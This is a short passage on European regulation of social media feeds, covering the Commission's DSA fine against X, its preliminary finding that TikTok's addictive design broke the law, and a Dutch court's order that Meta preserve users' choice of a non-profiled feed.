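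The European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million over verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. The case did not concern how X's feed affects its users. In February 2026, the Commission addressed such effects more directly in a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, citing infinite scrolling, autoplay and the highly personalised recommender. The company can respond to a preliminary finding before any final decision.

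In October 2025, a Dutch court ruled on the option of a feed without profiling, in a case that the digital rights group Bits of Freedom had brought against Meta. Facebook and Instagram offered such a feed but kept returning people to the personalised one, and the court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice of feed. Such a ruling protects that choice, but the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues suggests that it may not undo the effects the personalised feed has already had.
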